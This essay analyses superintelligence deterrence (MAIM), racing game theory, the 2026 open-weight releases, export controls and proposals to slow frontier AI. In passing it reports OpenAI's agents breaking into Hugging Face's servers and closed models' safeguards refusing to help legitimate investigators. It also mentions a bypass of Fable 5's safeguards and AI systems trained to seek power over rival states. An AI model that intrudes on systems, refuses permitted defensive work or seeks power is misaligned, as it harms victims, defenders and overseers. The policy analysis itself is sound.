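MAIM also requires a state to know when its rival has become dangerous. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives four reasons why this may be difficult. Chips and data centres are easier to observe than new algorithms, which can matter as much. A breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to respond. A state would have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites. The spying itself could raise tensions, since an agent who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to copy its work.

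His main example is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it with much less money and hardware than American companies were using for frontier models. R1's weights were open, so outsiders could study it after its release, but this didn't help anyone anticipate it.

A state might lose everything by overlooking a real bid for dominance, or start a war by attacking a harmless data centre. Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids were rare. Suppose that 10 out of 200 suspicious projects are real bids, and that analysts judge each project correctly 90% of the time. They would flag nine of the real bids, but also 19 of the 190 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. A state could avoid most of these errors by waiting for more evidence, if it had time.

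How much time a government would have to act is disputed. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. If spies needed two months to confirm a recursion and their government needed another month to act, it could act three months before a six-month recursion finished, but a three-week recursion would finish before the spies had confirmed it.

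It is also difficult to decide where to draw the line. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a rival advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at full automation of AI research, as distinct from research in which AI only assists. But laboratories are approaching full automation gradually, so a foreign intelligence service would have to distinguish a laboratory that had automated nearly all its research from one that had automated all of it. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, similarly warns that the phases of the competition may blur together if the arrival of AGI is neither sudden nor observable.

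Hendrycks and Khoja argue that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has tested them by taking down the US power grid. States could start with a vague line and clarify it through talks, or if necessary through minor acts of sabotage. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a state that shuts down a power grid knows it has attacked someone, while a laboratory that automates a little more of its research each month might cross a vague line without noticing.

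### Coercion, escalation and a temporary defence

Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other's laboratories with near-paranoia and is ready to strike on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that sabotage is self-defence that preserves the balance of power. They expect international norms to change as governments recognise the stakes. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments currently regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous.

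They also argue that the risk of war comes from the race itself, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives this some support, warning that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. At least one American analyst has proposed that Washington consider preventive strikes on Chinese data centres if China gets close to AGI first. States may well consider sabotage without a doctrine, but that doesn't mean a doctrine makes things safer. Clear warnings could prevent a misunderstanding, but a government that has publicly promised to attack may find it harder to back down.

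Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing to AGI, offer a qualified defence of deterrence. A race would also increase the risk of nuclear war, and they can't tell whether racing or deterrence is more dangerous. Deterrence might at least give states time to make AI systems safer and to negotiate. They think it is especially worth considering if there is good evidence that a catastrophe or a decisive advantage is near.

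Deterrence by sabotage would gain only limited time, because better chips, better algorithms and ways of training a model across many sites would eventually let developers pass today's frontier without large data centres. Defences would improve too. If AI systems fixed security flaws so well that cyberattacks stopped working, a state could threaten only missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard that as dangerously unstable, since a state could strike the wrong building if a rival hid its projects. They also worry that states would train their AI systems to seek power over rival states, which might make those systems harder for anyone to control.

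### Whether restraint could be stable

Some critics of MAIM say that, unlike MAD, it has no stable equilibrium. Superintelligence promises wealth as well as danger, they argue, and a state that considers the possible gain infinite will pursue it whatever the punishment. This argument depends on the assumption of infinite gain. If G is infinite in the formula above, only guaranteed sabotage can deter a state, but an infinite prize would make nuclear deterrence fail as well. If G is large but finite, whether the threat of sabotage deters depends on the other values in the formula.

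Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to compare racing with holding back. In the usual argument for racing, two states each get a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs overstate the benefits of winning and understate the dangers, so they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and the payoff when both race to 1.

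| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from holding back | 3 | 0 |
| Payoff from racing | 3 | 1 |

Only the order of these numbers matters. A state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it is still better off racing if its rival races. Mutual restraint and a race are both equilibria, and fear can move the states from restraint to a race.

Adding sabotage to this game gives a more favourable result than the critics expect. A penalty on the state that races alone would bring its payoff below 3, so restraint would be clearly better when the rival holds back. If the state that held back could also stop a racing rival, its payoff would rise from 0, and once it passed 1, restraint would be better whatever the rival did. MAIM could therefore be stable, but only if sabotage worked well and both states knew it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly say that the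 main players must already believe in MAIM for it to work.

More recent studies also look for ways out of the dilemma. A study RAND announced in February 2026 found that the race could be a prisoner's dilemma, but that the United States and China might cooperate if they judged that the risks of speed outweighed the benefits of arriving first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models their competition as a series of interactions, which is more realistic than a single choice because each country can react to what the other has done.

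### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr would replace MAIM with a formal promise between the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Each country would protect itself by keeping up in AI and by dispersing, hiding and hardening its infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could reassure other countries, for example by writing respect for their sovereignty into the instructions that govern its AI models.

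These proposals conflict with MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable to sabotage. If a state dispersed its data centres to survive an attack, it would look to a rival that relied on sabotage as if it were preparing to race. Mazarr thinks the danger of a sudden bid for dominance is small anyway, because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields. METR's evidence that progress has roughly doubled in speed counts against his slow timetable. It doesn't refute his point about small steps, since research can accelerate greatly without any single leap.

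### Published weights and sabotage

Sabotage can disable targets such as a training run, a data centre or a supply of chips. Published weights offer no such target, because destroying the publisher's data centres does not affect the copies people in many countries have already made. A state that wanted to stop a model from spreading would have to act before its release.

Building the next model still takes a lot of chips, which a saboteur can attack as before. But a release could increase the number of projects worth watching, because recipients could use the published model to automate their own research. Suppose spies have a 90% chance of detecting any one recursion. They would detect all of them 59% of the time if there were five, but only 12% of the time if there were twenty. The real increase in projects would be smaller, since few recipients have enough chips to attempt a recursion.

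Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang pair deterrence with nonproliferation, which aims to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Sabotage can restrain a state with a large AI project, but a terrorist group with a downloaded model has no such project to sabotage. They therefore call for controls on advanced chips and better protection of model weights.

That protection is meant to stop terrorists, not superpowers. Stealing weights is one of the milder ways a state can respond to a rival's progress. A reply posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article defends the proposal by calling such theft "arguably a type of maiming attack", because it narrows the gap between the two states. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that publishing a dangerous model could be worse than losing it to a rival state, and they reject open weights as a policy for such models. A government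 that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, while a public release also gives it to the groups that nonproliferation is supposed to exclude.

Security would have to be good enough to keep out criminals but not a rival's intelligence service. Many companies may already be near that point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach the second or third level on a five-level scale, where the top level means withstanding the most capable state attackers. But it would be odd for a government to leave its companies exposed on purpose. *AI Security Priorities* recommends the opposite, a commitment to respond to the theft of weights with measures such as economic sanctions. If that worked, it would deter the theft that keeps rivals close together.

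A threat to publish a strong model could support MAIM in one way. States fear the gap between their own AI and a rival's, and publishing a strong model narrows that gap without an attack. If an American company published its best model, China would have less reason to fear an American monopoly, and so less reason to sabotage American data centres. A threat to publish might even seem a peaceful alternative to a cyberattack.

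Publishing weights would undermine the regime in most other ways. It does not reduce the risk of a rival losing control of its system, which is half the reason for MAIM, and it lets more people take the same risk. It also leaves the rival's project running, while successful sabotage would at least delay it. Finally, nobody can take back published weights, whereas MAIM relies on measured steps that a state can stop once the rival backs down.

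A company that threatens to publish its model's weights already gives its own government a reason to act first. A foreign government that expected the release to arm terrorists would have the same reason, and might attack the company's data centres or staff. Washington would also find it hard to negotiate limits with Beijing if a private company could change the balance between them by publishing a model's weights.

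If the aim is to reassure one rival government, secretly giving it the weights would narrow the gap as much as publishing them, without releasing them to everyone else.

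## How open models from other developers change the competition

A threat to publish a model is weaker if other developers have already published one nearly as good. Several developers, most of them Chinese, did so in 2026.

### The open releases of 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 13 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. *Model Panic*, an essay from R Street, an American policy institute that opposes restrictions on open models, puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. That performance comparison is generous, since government testers found the model four to seven months behind.

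Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in mid-July and published the weights on July 27. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third for overall intelligence, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). K3 cost a third as much to use as Fable 5. Within days of K3's launch, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to publish it too.

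American developers also published weights. Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, debuted in the same week as K3 with an open-weight model that customers can adapt, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. On October 15 Meta released an 816-billion-parameter model, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta kept its best model closed, although its chief executive argues for making superintelligence broadly available. It had launched that model, described in *Muse Wonder* (2026), three days earlier and offered it only as a hosted service.

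Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched on October 23, came closer to the frontier than any other open model. It is K3 with much more post-training. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). K3 scores 44. Moonshot published the new weights in November, and closed developers have since released stronger models.

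K3.1 Pro's performance varies by task. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it beat Opus 5.5 at operating business software but scored 52% to Opus 5.5's 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. In Moonshot's own tests of scientific computing, it scored 38 to GPT-6 Astra's 68. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing it. Its score on Artificial Analysis' index of cyber skills was still 64%, up from K3's 41%.

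People use these models heavily. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens in one week of November on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among competing models. That was their 29th consecutive week in first place. That week's usage, about 17 trillion tokens a day, is small compared with the 500 trillion a day used within China.

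### Why Chinese developers publish

In March 2024, before Moonshot had published its Kimi models, its founder Yang Zhilin said that releasing a leading model "would very likely be irrational", but that companies which had fallen behind might do it to stir things up. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) quote him in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper for the Takshashila Institution in India. His reasoning matches the game theory result from Mladenovic and colleagues that the players furthest behind have the most reason to publish.

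Publishing a model is a cheap way to find customers. A startup can build a legal assistant on a free Kimi model, to use Yang's example, and later pay for related services. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), explains that Chinese developers hope to steer users of their free models towards paid products. Alibaba, for instance, sells the cloud computing on which many people run its Qwen models. The brief cautions that nobody yet knows how much money this will make.

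A shortage of computing power may be another reason Chinese laboratories release their models openly. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, cites an estimate that four American companies spent at least $350 billion on capital projects in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Another estimate put the Chinese figure at $98 billion. Developers with few chips benefit if other companies host their models and improve on them. Chinese laboratories also build on each other's releases, so they don't have to repeat the same training.

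Kotasthane and colleagues reject the idea that Chinese companies publish their models because they can't serve enough users themselves. Alibaba has more chips than any other Chinese company and also publishes the most, and Chinese cloud providers have had spare capacity. This is a good argument about Alibaba, but Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in July. The chip shortage may be easing. In June the delivery company Meituan released a trillion-parameter model that it had trained and run entirely on Chinese chips, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026).

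The Chinese government wants AI to spread quickly through the economy without depending on foreign software, and open models help with both. Luong reports that some provinces offered to cut data centres' power bills by as much as half and that several local governments fund open-source AI. But Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support, and they also describe competitive pressure to publish models. Baidu, whose chief executive had long defended closed models, released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025.

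A widely used model can also shape technical standards. By the end of 2025, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 variants of Qwen to Hugging Face. Luong warns that American companies could keep a narrow lead in capability and still lose influence over the standards others follow.

Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or has simply adapted to its circumstances. The answer affects how long the releases will last. If Yang still believes what he said in 2024, a Chinese company that took a clear lead would have good reason to stop publishing its best model.

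### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

American companies and officials say that some of China's progress comes from distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had distilled its Claude models using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, Hoodline (2026) reported. In April the White House accused China-backed groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

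On July 22, within a week of K3's launch, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a more specific charge, writing, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation and switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also alleged that it had used advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand, probably for training. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that Moonshot denied distilling Fable, while Anthropic's head of public policy backed the administration and called the activity "IP theft and industrial espionage". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already threatened sanctions against models built on stolen technology, according to Quartz (2026).

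CyberScoop noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Kotasthane and colleagues mention other evidence: K3 has identified itself as Claude when asked what it is, and in agentic tasks the older Kimi K2 resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 more closely than some Claude models resemble each other. Neither proves the charge, because a model can learn to call itself Claude from conversations posted online, and the comparison of behaviour concerns an earlier Kimi model.

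The dates also gave Moonshot little time to copy from Fable 5, which was offline from June 12 to July 1. Moonshot could have queried it only before the shutdown and in the two weeks before K3's launch. Some copying from Claude is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't establish that Fable 5 contributed much to K3.

If the charge is true, a leading developer starts to lose its advantage as soon as it sells access to its model, because competitors can copy some of the model's abilities and publish the result. Open models would then partly depend on closed ones, and would improve more slowly if the leaders stopped selling access to their best models.

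### What remains of the release threat

If the best open model is four months behind A's model, A can move everyone else forward by at most four months by publishing its model. To move them further, A would have to publish a model it has not yet released.

The earlier example, in which any developer with more than 0.42 of total capability takes everything, shows how quickly the threat weakens. A and B both started at 100, and A's release raised the rest of the world from 50 to 100. Now suppose open models from other developers have already raised the rest of the world above 50.

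| Rest of the world before A publishes | Level B needs to win if A stays closed | Level B needs to win if A publishes | Jumps by B that the threat deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 109 | 145 | 109 to 133 |
| 60 | 116 | 145 | 116 to 125 |
| 70 | 123 | 145 | None |
| 90 | 138 | 145 | None |

Once the rest of the world reaches about 66, the threat of release deters nothing. For example, if the rest were at 90 and B jumped to between 138 and 145, A's release would still stop B from winning everything. But B would end up with at least 0.41 of the total, up from 0.34 at the start, so it would jump anyway.

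B is also much further from dominance than before. It needs a jump of 38% to win with the rest at 90, up from 9% with the rest at 50. Other developers' open models therefore have most of the effect A's release would have had, without any threat from A. Neither they nor A could stop a jump above 145.

An open model gives people the weights but not the chips to run them, so 90 is probably too high for the rest of the world today. But the threat fails even at a much lower number.

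### Shorter and less profitable leads

A developer of closed models earns most from a new model while nobody else offers anything comparable. Suppose a model costs $4 billion to develop and is on sale for a year. It earns $1 billion a month while it is clearly ahead, and $200 million a month once an open model catches up.

If the lead lasts the whole year, the developer earns $8 billion in profit. If it lasts four months, the profit falls to $1.6 billion, and at two months the developer only breaks even. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a difference of a few months in the lead can determine whether a frontier model is worth building.

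An open model can take customers from the best closed model without matching it. One investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' requests and leave the hardest 5% to OpenAI and Anthropic. Mozilla's technology chief said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for routine work. A company that hosts another developer's open model also has no development costs to recover. Even Moonshot, which developed K3.1 Pro, charges half as much for it as Anthropic does for Opus 5.5.

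According to Francis (2026), an essay in Palladium Magazine, the damage to the leading companies was limited, at least as of August, when they were still very well funded and their valuations were approaching $1 trillion. Customers may keep paying more for the best model or for a supplier they trust.

A lead can be less profitable and still be just as dangerous. A government that wants a military advantage doesn't need to sell its model, and a laboratory that uses a model to automate its own research benefits even if it has no customers. In these cases, open models reduce the danger only if they are good enough to help others keep up.

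### What switching off Fable 5 achieved

The US Commerce Department issued an order on June 12, 2026, that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 worldwide. The order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

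The department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence for some kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter relied on two provisions. One is a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The other is a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. The essay calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain" because someone who sends a prompt never receives the model, so access may not count as an export. A lawsuit filed on June 23 made a similar argument.

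A week later, on June 30, the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models could find them too, so withdrawing Fable 5 did not eliminate that ability.

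R Street argues more broadly that governments can restrict a model but not a capability. Two security companies, Vidoc and Aisle, used older open models to get results comparable to those of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the same software. Aisle compared its method to using "a thousand adequate detectives" instead of one brilliant one. This evidence is only partly convincing, because flaws may be easier to find in software where Mythos has already found some.

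The suspension did make a difference for Fable 5's more advanced abilities. GLM-5.2 appeared the next day, but people compared it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic had kept online. In July, K3 came close to Fable 5 in general ability, but no open model could build complete exploits until GLM-5.3 in August. If the suspension had continued, it would have kept some abilities from the public for a month or two and others for longer. A government that switches off a hosted model therefore gains roughly the time open models need to catch up.

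It also gives customers a reason to switch to models that nobody can turn off. Z.ai's founder lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models" when GLM-5.2 came out. A provider's safeguards can also block legitimate work. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, safeguards on closed AI tools blocked requests to help investigate because they couldn't distinguish the defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2 on its own computers to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions.

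### Countries without frontier laboratories

Most countries have no laboratory that can build a frontier model. If the United States cuts off their access to its hosted models, they can still use open models, which are several months behind the frontier. This makes it harder for the United States to use access as leverage. Some countries already build on open models. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, based its language model for Southeast Asia on Alibaba's Qwen.

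A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer stops publishing, but it soon becomes outdated. A country that relies on open models therefore depends on developers continuing to release new ones. Beijing is reportedly considering limits on exports of model weights.

Countries may also depend on foreign suppliers for the computers that run a model. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that Huawei offers DeepSeek's models through its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in Africa. A customer of that service relies on Huawei's computers, even though the weights are public. To be independent of its suppliers, a country needs its own copy of the model and enough chips to run it.

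Kotasthane and colleagues advise India to use both American and Chinese models and to develop its own strengths in applications and industrial data. Muse Spark Open makes it easier to use both by giving countries an American open model as an alternative to the stronger Chinese ones. A country with two sources is less exposed to a decision by the American or Chinese government.

### Deterrence or ordinary competition

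Chinese developers release open models to win customers, gain influence and keep up with each other. They don't offer to stop if American companies hold back. An American company faces about the same loss from these releases whether it races ahead or not, so they don't deter it from racing.

Open models from other developers make a lead less valuable, which resembles deterrence by denial. But a country facing a fortified border is safe if it doesn't attack, whereas a laboratory that stops improving its model will soon fall behind the open ones. This pressure is competition rather than deterrence, although open models can make deterrence less necessary by keeping laboratories close in capability.

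Distillation is a partial exception. If followers copy a leader's new model and publish the result, the leader suffers a penalty that it could have avoided by not offering the model to customers. This discourages the leader from selling the model but not from building it, because the leader could still use it privately.

Competition of this kind also doesn't reveal or prevent secret projects. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in July that the most dangerous model might be one "trained in secret and handed only to the People's Liberation Army", as Fierce Network reported. A similar American project would worry China just as much. Open models would reduce the danger of such a project only if they were no more than a few months behind it.

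### Racing harder and withholding more

Shorter leads could also speed up the race. In the example above, a developer whose lead lasts two months only breaks even on each model. It could try to profit by releasing better models more often, which would leave less time for safety testing.

Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, expects the opposite and called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". The logic is that a company that earns less from each model has less to spend on the next one. OpenAI competes with open models, so Ball has an interest in the argument, but it could still be right. Which effect is stronger depends on whether investors keep funding frontier research when its profits shrink.

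Francis, who runs a company that sells AI to police forces, thinks the US government would step in if private money ran out. He describes Chinese open releases as an economic attack on American military development, whatever their motive. In his view, the government should pay for frontier training and keep the full models for itself and its partners, while the public gets weaker versions. This would also deprive foreign companies of the best models to distil.

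American developers have already withheld some models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations, and that in June the government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. But in Anthropic's case, the main concern was that people would use the models for cyberattacks, not that competitors would copy them. There is little evidence so far that Chinese open releases caused these restrictions.

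If the leaders withheld more, the gap between their best models and the open ones would probably grow, and a threat to publish would regain some of its effect. In the example, the threat would work again once the rest of the world had fallen below about 66. By then, though, the model might belong to a project the government funded and controlled, in which case its developer would no longer be free to publish it.

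## Whether governments and agreements can restrain open releases

A developer can threaten to publish its model only if its government allows it to. Slowing down achieves little if someone else keeps improving an open model. Both the threat and the slowdown depend in large part on how far governments can control the release of weights.

### Where governments can intervene

A government has the most control before the weights are public. It can require a licence for a whole class of models or write to a single company, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026. The United States has no general rule on weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models, but not of models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang (2026),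 in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights. That goes too far for closed models, because giving a foreigner access to the weights probably counts as an export, according to the Harvard Law Review. The conclusion is more accurate for open models, since American export rules exempt widely disseminated software.

If that exception covers newly posted weights, a company would do best to publish without warning, which it can't do once it has made a threat.

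After a model's weights are published, the developer has no service to shut down, and copies are in many countries. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Three candidates are computing power, hosting and distillation.

Limits on computing power slow the development of new models but don't affect those already released. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open models, chief executive Dario Amodei opposed banning such models and called for tighter controls on chips. He argued that China can't build stronger models than the United States without American chips. Chinese developers have got round such controls by using data centres abroad, according to CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this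 remote access (Kurland, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, 2026).

Few people own enough chips to run a model as large as Kimi K3, so if a government ordered hosting companies in its country to drop the model, most of their customers would lose access to it. But a foreign host could still offer it, and a criminal group using a smaller model needs no host. Amodei similarly argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

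Distillation is partly a technical problem. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from altering the history of a conversation with Claude, a technique that had helped some of them extract its reasoning. By mid-October, the US government had accused Moonshot of distillation but had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist for it.

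### Weights and free speech

The First Amendment may limit the US government's power to restrict model weights before developers publish them. If publishing weights is a form of speech, requiring developers to get permission first is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow.

Lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects model weights as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mostly work as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare instead describes language models as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, and argues that courts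 should apply their strictest test to any restriction. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

If the government ordered a company not to publish a model, the company would therefore have an arguable case. But if the lawsuit took a year, open-weight developers would probably have matched the model by the time the company could publish it, even if it won.

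### China's talks and draft export controls

The Chinese government can use legal or other means to stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* The government allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently considered the risks acceptable.

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The talks also covered unreleased models. Officials suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law, Cheung and Wang report. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* stressed at the time that no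 decision had been made.

Chinese legal scholars had proposed tiered rules. At a roundtable that a court convened in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers of basic models would only have to file paperwork with a regulator. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Models that bear directly on national security would generally not be published. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the case for tiers to the public.

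Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because the strongest models need expensive hardware and the state monitors online platforms closely. A serious cyberattack, or proof that a model had helped someone create a pathogen, seems more likely to change officials' minds. Officials may also expect American laboratories to run into new dangers first, which would give China time to block its own releases. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that most recipients of a published model lack the computing power to threaten China with it, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models. That argument, like the expectation that American laboratories will run into dangers first, becomes weaker as Chinese models approach the frontier.

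On October 16 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published draft additions to China's list of export-controlled technologies. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would prohibit some exports and require licences for others:

- Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports a ban on exporting the core technology of models trained on the country's key sensitive data. The ban would also cover AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.
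- The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).
- Top-ranked foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, are also among the targets, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

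AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls would not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, or to technology that is already public. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The draft is almost the reverse of American policy in June, when the Commerce Department cut off access to two hosted models under rules that make an exception for published software. If China applied its controls strictly, its developers could still sell access to their best models abroad but might not be able to release them openly.

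Public consultation on the draft closed on November 15, and the ministries don't appear to have issued a final list by early December. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since October 16. Open releases have continued. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 within days of the draft, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish before the rules become final.

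Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the proposed revision to China's export controls as routine and not directed at any country. The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is signalling that it could stop the flow of open models, without doing so now. The column's interpretation better fits the continued releases of open models.

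### Two leaders agree and a third developer publishes

Leading American developers have proposed restraint of their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on September 12, 2026, for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, moves on to agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with coordination that includes China. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours and leaders at Google and xAI within a day, according to *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026).

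In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

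Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, since neither wants to slow down while the other takes advantage. In such a dilemma, both companies would do better if both slowed down than if both raced. Embedded evaluators could make an agreement possible by letting each company check that the other is keeping to it.

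A and B can't check C, a third developer that has signed no agreement and publishes its models. Suppose A and B still get 3 each if C also holds back, but 0 if they slow down and C catches up. If r is the chance that C holds back, an open-ended slowdown is worth 3r to each, so it beats racing only when r is above one-third. A shorter slowdown that ends before C catches up would bring some of the safety benefit without the risk. If the shorter slowdown is worth 2, the open-ended one is better only when r is above two-thirds.

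A payoff of 0 may be too pessimistic if the rival publishes its model. A and B could download C's model, so C could catch up with them but would struggle to get far ahead, whereas a secretive C could overtake them. But the purpose of slowing down is to make powerful models safe before people use them, and C's release would let anyone run a similarly powerful model without safeguards.

A could try to enforce the agreement by threatening to publish its own model if B cheats. Publishing it would punish B, but it would also give C a better model and end the slowdown for everyone.

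Jake Gold, a software engineer, asked Amodei to support a very different law, requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. That could slow the race by making each new model less profitable. But the law would not apply to internal models, so a laboratory could keep its best model private and use it to build the next one, which is the process that worries Amodei most.

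### How long a slowdown can last

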